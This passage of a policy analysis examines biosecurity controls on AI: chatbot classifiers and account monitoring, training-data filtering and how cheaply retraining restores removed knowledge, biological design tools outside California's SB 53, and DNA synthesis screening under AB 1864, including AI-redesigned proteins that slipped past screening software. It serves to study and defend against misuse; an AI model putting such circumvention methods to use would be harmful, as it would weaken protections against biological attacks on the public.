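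OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Vetted organizations can apply to use OpenAI's main models for such work through its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. OpenAI also has a specialized model, which became available to eligible organizations worldwide in September 2026, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), the conditions at the model's launch included legitimate research, work that improves human health, and strong security.

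These programs admit organizations, so a scientist at a university or drug company is more likely to benefit than someone working alone. They also verify a user's identity but not the user's intentions.

Account monitoring has the same problem. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on accounts it had blocked. McPhillips (2026) writes in the CNN story *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the company found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity and described five cases in detail. The users were working scientists who had got around regional restrictions and tried to obscure the purpose of their research, but Anthropic could not tell whether they meant any harm.

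Monitoring found activity that the real-time safeguards had not stopped. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that the company blocked the users voluntarily. SB 53 requires such monitoring only if a company commits to it in its framework.

### Leaving hazardous material out of training

Data filtering acts earlier than the other measures, because it is meant to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. To test this, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several small language models from scratch. Software flagged every document that contained at least two suspicious terms, about 8% of the main collection. In the stricter version, the researchers deleted all the flagged documents. In the milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage of training and restored the ones that seemed harmless.

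Filtering the training text took less than 1% of the computing used for training. That share should be smaller for larger models, because the computing needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of subjects related to biological threats, and O'Brien and colleagues found no decline in unrelated abilities. The keyword list also caught legitimate research, so the filtered models might be less useful to virologists.

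The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of threat-related text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models protected by methods applied after training. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens is not much. They think an attacker would find it harder to obtain good material, since one set of fairly harmless substitute documents and test questions cost over $200,000 to make.

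Filtering leaves a serious gap because a model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. The researchers respond that a person who can find a document can read it without a model's help. That argument is weaker for beginners, who may need the model to explain what they have found. None of the defenses in the study withstood the strongest combined attack.

The models were also far weaker than today's and handled only text. The researchers measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions and similar tests. The results may not carry over to a model that reasons well enough to work out what its developer removed.

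### Open-weight models

Filtering matters most for open-weight models, because it is the only one of the five measures that remains reasonably effective in a downloaded copy. O'Brien and colleagues note that users can undo other built-in protections with at most a few hundred steps of retraining. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider modified copies before release, while SB 53 leaves the matter to developers' frameworks.

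The value of safeguards on closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, depends partly on how soon an open-weight model can do the same things. Estimates of the lag differ:

- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average at four months for general ability in May 2026, and at six to seven months for cyber skills in October.
- *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones.

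The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, since developers cannot train on questions they have never seen. None of these figures measures biology. The gap there could be wider if open-weight developers filter their data, or narrower if they don't.

The protection from a model's safeguards can be short-lived. Two months after Anthropic activated its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, a model of roughly the same overall ability was available with weights that anyone can download. That model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 released in July 2025, scores about 146 on Epoch AI's general index, while Claude Opus 4 scores about 143. The uncertainty in each score is larger than the difference, and the index does not test virology in particular.

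Safeguards on closed models therefore mostly delay access to the newest abilities. A delay of four to ten months has some value because companies and governments can use the time to study those abilities and prepare other defenses, and each new generation of closed models brings another delay. But a developer that reports excellent classifiers under SB 53 has reduced only the risk from its own model, and an attacker willing to wait can use another developer's.

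### The case that safety is not a property of a model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that developers are looking for safety in the wrong place. Kapoor also led the work on marginal risk. Their essay from March 2024, AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, makes roughly this argument:

1. Whether an answer is harmful depends on what someone does with it. A phishing email can be a perfectly ordinary message that leads to a malicious web page.
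2. The model does not see this context, and an attacker can hide it.
3. An attacker can divide a harmful project into ordinary tasks. Most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are about synthetic biology in general.
4. To be sure of never helping a bioterrorist, a model would have to refuse all bioengineering. A less drastic rule will miss some attacks and block some honest users.
5. The main defenses should therefore be downstream, where attackers put the model's output to use. Email scanners do this for phishing, and checks on DNA orders could do it for biological weapons.

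Narayanan and Kapoor still want models to be tested, so that others get early warning of what attackers can do and can prepare. They also make an exception for content that is harmful regardless of its use.

Safety engineers take a similar approach to context. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that they traditionally judge a system in the setting where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on a certain type of road in certain weather. A general-purpose chatbot isn't limited to one setting, so its developer has to judge it without knowing who will use it or why.

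The second premise is strong. Anthropic had whole account histories in its five cases and still could not determine what the scientists intended. But a company that runs its own model can see more than a single question. It can read a series of questions, look at uploaded photographs, and ask for proof of employment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge part of this when they write that monitoring accounts is far easier than building safety into a model.

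The third premise is weaker because some steps in making a weapon do not look like ordinary biology, though many do. Marshall and colleagues got specialists to agree, over three rounds of review, on 249 questions that models should not answer for general users. They consider such material a tiny fraction of biology, so a model could refuse all of it and remain useful to almost every biologist. Claude Opus 5.5's low scores on harmless questions show that developers are not yet good at separating these from dangerous ones, but not that doing so is impossible.

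The fourth premise sets an impossible standard, since no safeguard needs to be certain of stopping every attacker.

### Why imperfect safeguards can still help

A direct response, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that blanket statements ruling out either approach are unhelpful. For biology, the best reason to put safeguards in the model is that beginners need so much help.

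Suppose a beginner needs dangerous answers to 12 questions, and a poor filter stops one such question in five. The chance of getting all 12 answers is 0.8^12, or about 7%. A filter that stops half of such questions would reduce the chance to about 1 in 4,000. An expert who needs only one answer would get it 80% of the time with the first filter and 50% with the second.

This calculation overstates the filters' protection because it assumes that the outcome of each question is independent and that the beginner never tries again or asks another model. A universal jailbreak invalidates the first assumption, because a trick that works on one question will probably work on the other eleven. Anthropic therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks and combines classifiers with monitoring, which can detect someone who keeps trying.

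Downstream controls have gaps too, and someone who gets past one may still fail because a chatbot refused to help earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a developer cannot make a model safe by itself, but that is not a reason to omit a classifier that adds little to computing costs, at least if the company gives legitimate biologists a quick way around the refusals.

Their argument is much stronger for open-weight models. Filtering the training data may hold back some users of a downloaded copy. Otherwise, an attack can be stopped only when the attacker tries to get materials, do the laboratory work, or release the result.

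## Biological design tools and smaller models outside the thresholds

SB 1047 and SB 53 leave out nearly all the AI models that biologists build for their own research. These are the kind of smaller, specialized models that Newsom warned about in his veto message.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

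RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an assessment of 57 of the most advanced tools. The assessors rated 13 of them red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning the tool should be reviewed individually. The other 29 got neither rating. Several of the red tools have capabilities such as predicting which mutations might help a virus evade immunity, which would interest both vaccine designers and attackers.

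### What a design tool does

A biological design tool works with the strings of letters that represent DNA and proteins. One of the largest is Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute and its partners. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained it to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence from the letters before it, much as a language model predicts the next word (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*).

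Biologists can use that ability in two ways. The first is to judge mutations. If the model gives a mutated sequence a much lower probability than the original, the mutation is probably harmful. Evo 2 can sort variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, in roughly this way.

The second is to write new DNA. A researcher supplies the start of a sequence and the model continues it. Given the beginning of a small bacterial genome, Evo 2 produced sequences of about 600,000 letters. Nearly 70% of their genes resembled known gene families, compared with 18% for Evo 2's predecessor. Brixi and colleagues checked this with software, which doesn't establish that such a genome would work in a living cell.

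ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, does similar work on proteins. It handles a protein's sequence, shape and function together, so a researcher can specify part of a shape and have the model fill in the rest. Unlike a chatbot, neither tool can give laboratory advice.

### How far below the threshold they are

A standard rule estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the units of training data, which for Evo 2 are single DNA letters. The factor is 6 because, for each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the model.

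Evo 2 has 40.3 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (40.3 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.25 × 10^24 operations

EvolutionaryScale reports that the largest version of ESM3 has 98 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion unique tokens using 10^24 operations. Estimating the operations from the parameters and unique tokens gives only 4.5 × 10^23, because the model went through much of its data more than once, for a total of about 1.8 trillion tokens. Using that total gives 1.06 × 10^24, which agrees with the company's figure.

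The table applies the same rule to three other models that Brixi and colleagues list.

| Model | Type | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | How far below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | DNA | 40.3 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.25 × 10^24 | 44 times |
| ESM3, largest version | Protein | 98 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.06 × 10^24 | 94 times |
| xTrimo Large | Protein | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^23 | 167 times |
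| DeepSeek V3 | General | 37 billion in use at once | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 30 times |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | General | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.7 times |

These figures are estimates, and the one for Evo 2, for example, leaves out the extra work of processing very long sequences. It would have to be 44 times too low to change the legal result. At the earlier examples' price of $100 million for 10^26 operations, training Evo 2 would have cost about $2.25 million, which is also far below SB 1047's cost threshold. All three biological models would also fall below AB 1's proposed threshold of 10^25 operations.

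### The federal threshold for biology

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set a separate threshold for these tools. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The reports had to cover training plans, security and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

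Evo 2 exceeds the lower threshold by a factor of about 22, and ESM3 by a factor of about 11. The order had no equivalent of SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, which would exclude most research institutes regardless of what models they trained.

A threshold of 10^23 operations would be low enough to cover some university laboratories, since a training run of that size would cost about $100,000 at the same price. It would still miss smaller tools that might be just as worrying, because compute is an even rougher proxy for danger in a specialized tool than in a chatbot. For example, a small model trained only on viruses could be more useful to an attacker than a large one trained on plants.

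### Why a specialized tool may escape SB 53 at any size

SB 53 applies only to foundation models, which it defines as models trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A model that doesn't meet all three conditions is outside the law, no matter how much compute was used to train it.

Evo 2 is a borderline case. Its developers, Brixi and colleagues, call it a "biological foundation model". Its training data covers all the main branches of life, and biologists can adapt it to many tasks, so the state could argue that it meets the first and third conditions. The second is harder to argue because Evo 2 outputs only DNA. Courts must interpret the law liberally, but the state read its definitions literally after the Hugging Face hack. On a literal reading, the developer has the better argument, which is that Evo 2 falls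 outside the definition.

If a company spent $200 million training a model that designs only proteins, using 2 × 10^26 operations, SB 1047 would have covered the model because the bill applied to any AI model above its compute and cost thresholds. Under SB 53, the company would probably have no obligations to the state for that model, even if its revenue were in the billions.

Nobody is known to have trained a biological tool with enough compute to meet the threshold, so for now the threshold excludes more tools than the definition does. But if California lowered the threshold for biology without changing the definition, the law would probably still not cover most of the tools the change was meant to reach.

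### What developers leave out of training

Some developers have taken precautions without a legal duty to do so. Brixi and colleagues excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, other animals and plants, from Evo 2's training data. In tests, the model predicted such sequences poorly, and its scores did not correlate with the measured effects of mutations in proteins from human viruses. When the researchers tried to make it produce human viral proteins, the results were essentially random. They warned that further training might undo the protection.

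EvolutionaryScale removed a large set of viral proteins from the training data for ESM3-open, the small version that anyone can download. It offers the larger versions through its own servers.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested how well this kind of filtering lasts. They trained protein models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

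The filtering worked at first, and it worked better in larger models. As the models grew, the filtered ones gained on average only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, and performance on some others barely changed. A developer that reports only an average could therefore overstate what its filter does.

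Further training then restored almost all of the lost ability. Even for the largest model, the computing cost about $80 at most. By the six-times rule, this training used around 0.4% of the compute used to train the original model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) had already found that data filtering in Evo 2 is not very robust to further training.

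The $80 covers computing but not the skill or the data. Maiwald and colleagues measured how well the models predict features of proteins, which is quite different from designing a dangerous virus. The cost of recovery rose with model size, so it would probably be higher for a model as large as Evo 2.

Still, the result makes data filtering look weaker than it did in the language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to undo the filtering in those models would also cost less than $100, but collecting suitable text was the greater obstacle. Suitable data is probably easier to collect for sequence models, because biologists routinely publish the sequences they study.

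Filtering is also least effective against the people who could do the most with the tool. A trained computational biologist could both retrain a DNA model and use it, while a beginner may be unable to retrain one and has little use for it anyway.

### Whether to extend the law to these tools

The best reason for leaving the tools outside the thresholds is that they are hard to use and mainly help experts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry group of leading AI companies, lists what a user typically has to do: choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, write custom scripts, interpret technical output, and connect several tools. Few people can do all of this, and they would still have to make the design in a laboratory.

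Zakaria (2026) writes in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that the tools could also speed up drug discovery and vaccine development by supplying insights that once took years of experiments. A broad rule would burden many university researchers whose tools pose no special risk, and the resulting delay could harm patients.

These arguments are weaker than they were in 2024, because general models can now do some of the expert's work. The Frontier Model Forum cites a June 2026 RAND evaluation in which AI agents could do the initial steps of choosing and operating biological tools. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that, with OpenAI's biological filters switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools and running protein-design workflows.

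An agent that can rebuild a published tool also weakens any rule that depends on restricting access to the original. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, describes recent progress in biological tools as steady and incremental, but says coding agents have matured in ways that lower the barriers to computational biology. The change in risk may therefore come more from more people being able to use the tools than from improvements in the tools.

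SB 53 deals with part of this. It excludes harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" only if the model did not materially contribute. If an attacker had a frontier model run Evo 2, Evo 2's developers would have no duty under the law, but the frontier model's developer could not dismiss the risk by pointing out that Evo 2 produced the sequence. A large developer should therefore test its model together with biological tools, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends.

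That division is sensible when the general model runs on a company's own servers, because the company can watch what its agent does and stop it, which the developer of a downloadable tool can't do. The division leaves a gap when the agent is also open-weight, because then nobody can watch it.

If California extends its law, a rule based on what a tool can do would fit the risk better than a compute threshold. The state could require developers of tools in something like RAND's red category to disclose what data they left out and how the model performed after further training. Disclosing the omitted data would add little burden, since Brixi and colleagues did it voluntarily. The state could reach at least some important developers, because many of the people who built Evo 2 worked at Stanford and the University of California. But most countries with such tools are outside its jurisdiction,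 and the ratings would need constant updating. RAND is developing an observatory to track new tools and a calculator that developers can use to rate their own. Using the calculator will be voluntary, and RAND does not intend the result as a safety certificate.

### When a general model designs the protein

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models could design proteins themselves by reasoning and writing code. In the first laboratory experiment, the models designed small proteins meant to stick to a chosen target, as many drugs do.

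A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), gives the detailed results:

- GPT-6.2 designed the shapes. Specialized models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test.
- Of 322 designs tested, 35 bound to their targets (10.9%), with at least one success for each of the five targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design tool, reported 19%.
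- In a second experiment, GPT-6 redesigned parts of existing antibodies. Of 182 redesigned sequences for small antibodies, 128 bound (70%). Of 272 fragments based on antibody drugs, 179 still bound (66%).
- On a computer benchmark, OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

The 10.9% and the 19% come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough. The first experiment doesn't show that GPT-6.2 can replace specialized tools, because the model used them for two of the steps. The antibody results are higher, probably because the starting antibodies already worked. The benchmark result is the most striking, but nobody has yet confirmed it in a laboratory.

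Making a protein bind to a target is an ordinary medical task and has little direct bearing on weapons. The results matter for California because they show protein design moving from a kind of model that SB 53 leaves out to a kind it covers. A large developer whose general model can design proteins must consider, under its framework, whether that ability could contribute to a catastrophe. The relevant thresholds are Anthropic's and OpenAI's higher ones, which concern help to experts, because experts are best able to use a new protein design.

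### General models below the lines

Some capable general models also fall outside SB 53. The two in the table date from 2024 and are weak by today's standards, but they show how the thresholds work. Llama 3.1 was trained with more than a third of SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. DeepSeek V3 was trained with about a thirtieth, which would also be below AB 1's threshold.

A company can also get a capable model without training one. Under SB 53, a model's earlier training counts toward the compute threshold, so a fine-tuned copy of a frontier model is still a frontier model. But a person is a "frontier developer" only if they used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold themselves. A startup that downloads a frontier model and spends $50,000 adapting it to virology therefore appears to have no duties under the law.

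SB 53 affects smaller general models in two minor ways. It encourages but does not require frontier developers to report serious incidents involving them. Its whistleblower protections are also broader than its main duties and cover catastrophic risks from any of a frontier developer's foundation models. A safety employee at a large company who found that one of its smaller models gave dangerous help with weapons could report this to the Attorney General with legal protection, although the company would not have to publish anything about the model's risks.

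Legislators knowingly left these models out to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They wrote in the law's findings that models from such companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that more legislation might then be needed. Excluding these models was reasonable for a first law, but the findings include no test for when more legislation is needed. Open-weight models are several months behind the best closed ones, so that need could arise soon after a closed model first proves dangerous.

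The same finding mentions only foundation models, so it doesn't point to a future law on specialized tools. The Department of Technology's annual review of the law's definitions doesn't either. It covers "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "foundation model", the definition that could exclude a biological design tool of any size from the law.

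## AB 1864: screening DNA orders instead of models

SB 53 may never apply to a biological design tool, but a person who designs a dangerous sequence with one still needs physical DNA. Laboratories usually order DNA from specialist companies, which AB 1864 regulates. The companies' duties are the same whether the customer designed the sequence with Evo 2, got it from a chatbot or copied it from a journal. Although the Governor of California announced the law as part of the state's AI framework, it doesn't mention artificial intelligence.

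### How a company checks an order

The checks come from OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), guidance that a White House office issued in April 2024 and revised that September. The California Senate Health Committee (2026) summarizes them in *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers*, a title that all the committee analyses of AB 1864 share. A company works through roughly these steps:

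1. **Identity.** It finds out who the customer is, for every order.
2. **Comparison.** Software compares the ordered DNA, and the protein it would produce, with databases of known sequences. If the closest match belongs to a pathogen or toxin on a federal control list, the order contains a "sequence of concern". Sequences that also occur in unregulated organisms don't count.
3. **Legitimacy.** For a flagged order, the company checks that the customer works for a genuine institution and has a legitimate need for the DNA. It also asks whether the customer will pass the DNA on.
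4. **Follow-up.** It reports the order if it appears illegitimate.
5. **Records.** It keeps records of orders, so that investigators can later trace a piece of DNA to its buyer.

The software is fairly accurate. The committee cites a 2025 comparison in which six screening programs each detected more than 95% of the sequences of concern in a government test set and classified more than 97% of all the sequences correctly.

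Even so, most flagged orders are false alarms or come from honest researchers. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders, 100 of which contain a sequence of concern. If its software catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the rest, it flags 95 + 2,997 = 3,092 orders. Only about 3% of the flagged orders contain a sequence of concern, and vaccine researchers probably placed most of those. The hard part is therefore the third step, judging the customer.

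### What AB 1864 adds

The final text of AB 1864, on GovBuddy, is only about 1,200 words long because nearly all the substance is in the September 2024 federal framework. AB 1864 applies to companies that make synthetic DNA or RNA, or benchtop synthesis machines, in California, and to companies anywhere that sell or deliver these products to a customer in the state. Each company must follow the framework and post a public statement that it does.

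The framework is guidance, so most of its instructions use the word "should". AB 1864 makes every "should" a requirement and leaves anything "encouraged" as a recommendation. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $5,000 for each day a violation continues. Customers have no duties under the law.

AB 1864 has no urgency clause, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for California laws. It postpones by a year the parts of the framework that were due to start on 13 October 2026. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Compliance Table for Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* shows which parts those are:

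| | From January 2027 | From 13 October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of DNA to check | 200 letters or more | 50 letters or more |
| Several orders from one customer | No duty to consider them together | The company checks whether the pieces could form a sequence of concern |
| What counts as dangerous | Matches to federal control lists | The company also makes efforts to cover other sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity |
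| Benchtop machines | The maker checks the buyer | The machine also checks each sequence |

The maximum penalty for a full year would be about $1.8 million. That is more than SB 53's limit of $1 million for one violation, and it could fall on a far smaller company. The Senate Health Committee reports that the Department of Justice expects to spend $2.3 million a year on enforcement, including $1 million on outside consultants.

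The California Assembly Judiciary Committee (2026) doubted that the Attorney General could enforce some of the bill's duties. For instance, under the bill a manufacturer "should" have a process for assessing orders, "such as through verified user accounts", and a court would have to decide how good that process must be. The committee suggested clearer language, but legislators kept the general rule about "should".

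### Earlier bills and the opposition

Newsom had vetoed a similar bill, AB 70, in 2021. According to the California Assembly Health Committee (2026), the bill would have required DNA companies to join an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, or have the state health department verify their screening. Newsom objected that it would have charged companies fees before the program existed. He also questioned whether a patchwork of state and federal rules was the best way to handle an international problem.

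AB 1864 avoids the first objection because it creates no program to fund. As introduced in February 2026, it still gave the health department the small role of adopting later federal standards if they protected Californians equally well. Biocom California, a life-science trade group, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. The group argued that the department lacked biosecurity expertise, and that shorter screening lengths, wider lists and machines with built-in screening would be costly and of uncertain benefit.

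In May, legislators removed the health department from the bill and made the September 2024 framework the only version that counts. They kept the technical requirements Biocom disliked, although the final text delays them. The Senate committees received no opposition to the amended bill, and the Assembly approved it 78 to 0. The maximum penalty was still $1,000 a day in late June, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026). Legislators raised it to $5,000 before the final vote in August.

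AB 1864 had an easier time than SB 1047 partly because it called for something many companies already did. Its sponsors could point to a finished federal document and software for implementing it. Developers had nothing comparable for testing AI models in 2024.

### Who checks the checkers

An attestation is a company's own statement that it meets the framework. Twist Bioscience (2024), a large California supplier, published one signed by its chief executive, promising to tell federally funded customers within 72 hours if it stopped doing so. Under AB 1864, a company can be sued if it posts such a statement and doesn't keep to it, but nobody has to inspect the company first.

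The Senate Health Committee describes a study in which the Engineering Biology Research Consortium ordered sequences of concern for customers of varying legitimacy. The consortium found that neither a company's attestation nor its membership of the industry group was enough to keep such DNA from going to fraudulent companies or home addresses.

The Attorney General could commission the same kind of test, and the consultant budget might pay for some. A failed test order would be much better evidence than a vague document. But legislators dropped the role of the health department, which was the body most likely to run tests routinely.

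Coverage is also a problem. A 2025 survey cited by the committee found that only 69 of more than 700 suppliers and manufacturers worldwide confirmed that they screen. Members of the industry group say they have about 80% of commercial capacity, so the companies that screen are mostly large ones. Some of the others may screen without saying so. But an attacker needs only one order, so the number of companies that screen matters more than their capacity.

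In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a target on behalf of the funder Sentinel Bio that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want attackers to be unable to tell which companies might let an order through. AB 1864's public attestations work against this second aim because they make it easier to see which companies have not made one. The tradeoff seems worthwhile inside California, where selling without an attestation will be illegal, but less so for companies outside the state's jurisdiction.

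### Proteins that screening software missed

Screening software checks for resemblance to known threats, but AI design tools can produce proteins that resemble them less. Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft researchers, tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, October 2025). They used openly available AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern, producing more than 70,000 variants, and found that four screening programs could not detect the variants reliably.

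The researchers alerted the software's maintainers before the public and helped develop a patch. Afterward, the programs caught an average of about 97% of the variants that were predicted by computer to be most likely to work like the original proteins. The team didn't make any of the proteins, and many of the variants would probably have failed in a laboratory, including some of the 3% that still got through.

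The study exposed weaknesses in the screening used in 2023, but its results are fairly encouraging for screening as a method, because companies can install an update in an afternoon and it then applies to every later order. The updates have to continue as design tools improve, however, and someone has to find each weakness before an attacker does.

AB 1864 doesn't plainly require a company to install the patch. The framework lets companies choose their software and defines sequences of concern by their closest match. From October 2027, companies should measure how well their screening works and improve it over time. Since "should" means "must" in California, the Attorney General could then argue that a company running outdated software is breaking the law.

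### Outside the state and on the laboratory bench

A company that makes DNA outside California and never sells to customers there has no duties under AB 1864. In "It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System" (*The Scientist*), a supporter of federal rules credits California for acting but warns that a patchwork of state laws would be easy to get around. The law does have some reach beyond the state, because a supplier that screens its California orders may find it simpler to screen all of them. The Senate Judiciary Committee thought the law would probably survive a constitutional challenge because it treats in-state and out-of-state companies alike.

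Benchtop machines are harder to control because a laboratory that owns one can make DNA without placing an order. Until October 2027, AB 1864 will require manufacturers to vet buyers, but the machines will not have to check anything. The framework also covers some machines acquired before the rules existed, because under it manufacturers are to sell their proprietary chemical supplies only to legitimate users. This control is useful only for machines that depend on such supplies.

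### Where the federal rules stand

Five weeks after Newsom signed AB 1864, the federal government replaced the framework that the law had just frozen.

The 2024 framework was a condition of federal research funding and relied on companies' own attestations. In May 2025, after revoking the Biden order behind it, President Trump told agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the main changes:

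- Federally funded researchers must buy DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must check every order of 50 letters or more with software that the federal standards agency, NIST, has verified, and keep records for at least eight years.
- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- NIST will test suppliers and screening software instead of trusting attestations.
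- Violators can lose their funding at once and be barred from more for up to five years.

The federal policy is stricter than AB 1864 but doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. AB 1864 covers those buyers in California. A supplier that meets the federal policy should meet most of the state's requirements, but it will have to attest to a document that the federal government no longer uses. One advantage of freezing the framework is that a future president cannot weaken California's rule by rewriting the federal one.

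NIST's new standards might still enter California law through the 2024 framework, which tells companies to use NIST standards, where available, to judge whether their software is good enough. AB 1864 excludes any later "revision, supplement, or successor" to the framework, but a technical standard is arguably none of these.

Biosecurity specialists welcomed the federal policy with reservations. In a Chinese account of reporting by Science, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Kevin Esvelt says the policy will make DNA harder to misuse, but some key terms are vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that it applies only to new benchtop machines and merely encourages manufacturers to replace or buy back old ones. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST has the money to do so much so quickly.

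Only Congress can require screening for every buyer in the country. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants legislators to merge two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists congressional gridlock among the obstacles but suggests that access to the American market could lead foreign suppliers to screen without a treaty.

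### Why AI executives asked for DNA screening

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists, former security officials and leaders of DNA companies in signing an open letter, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped organize the letter.

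The signatories cited AI systems' success on virology questions. They conceded that the evidence on present threats is "genuinely mixed" but thought that better models might erode the knowledge barriers that have held attackers back. They wrote that the case for screening is decades old and doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. They urged Congress to act that session and suggested that states consider basing rules on existing federal and industry guidelines, as AB 1864 does.

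The letter's signatories could disagree about testing models and still support screening DNA orders, which explains their unusual range. Lawrence Lessig, who had supported SB 1047, signed, and so did Sayash Kapoor, who had argued for defenses downstream of the models. Lofgren and Eshoo had called in 2024 for controls on physical tools as an alternative to testing models.

AI companies also have an interest in the proposal, because screening puts the cost on DNA companies. If an attacker uses a chatbot and the DNA company stops the order, the chatbot's developer avoids a catastrophe without having to build a better filter. But that interest doesn't explain why DNA companies support the proposal too. Many of them already screen voluntarily and compete with firms that don't. And Anthropic told California senators in its letter supporting AB 1864 that developers must also build safeguards into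 models.

Screening probably has a modest cost. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for each £1 spent on screening, and predicts similar results in the United States. It also mentions free screening software, which weakens Biocom's complaint about expense. The benefit estimate is much less certain than the cost estimate because it depends on how likely an attack is and how often screening would prevent one.

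### What each control can catch

A DNA check and a model safeguard look at different parts of an attack, so they miss different attackers.

| Case | Safeguards on a company's own model | DNA check |
|---|---|---|
| A beginner relies on a leading chatbot and orders DNA | Can refuse or notice the account | Can flag the order |
| Someone uses an open-weight model, or no AI, and orders DNA | No effect | Can flag the order |
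| Someone relies on a chatbot and works from a natural sample | Can refuse | No effect |
| Someone seeks help with a chemical or radiological weapon | Can refuse | No effect |
| A design is unlike any known threat | May refuse to help design it | May miss it |

The second row gives the best argument for AB 1864. Publishing a model's weights doesn't weaken a DNA check unless the model can design sequences that evade it. The check also applies to a specific order from an identifiable person, so a company can ask questions, refuse the order, or call the police. Anthropic, by contrast, could not tell what the scientists it blocked intended.

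DNA screening may also be less of an obstacle to legitimate biologists than chatbot filters are. A researcher whose order is flagged can prove where they work and then receive the DNA, whereas a chatbot's filter often blocks the request unless the researcher has verified access.

The third and fourth rows are the best argument for keeping model safeguards. AB 1864 doesn't address chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, except for toxins made from DNA. Even in biology, Gronvall points out, there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. The Assembly Health Committee relays the sponsors' example of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose biological program in the 1990s failed partly because it had to collect samples from nature. The sponsors cite this to show that synthesis removes a barrier, but it also shows that a determined group may try to do without synthesis.

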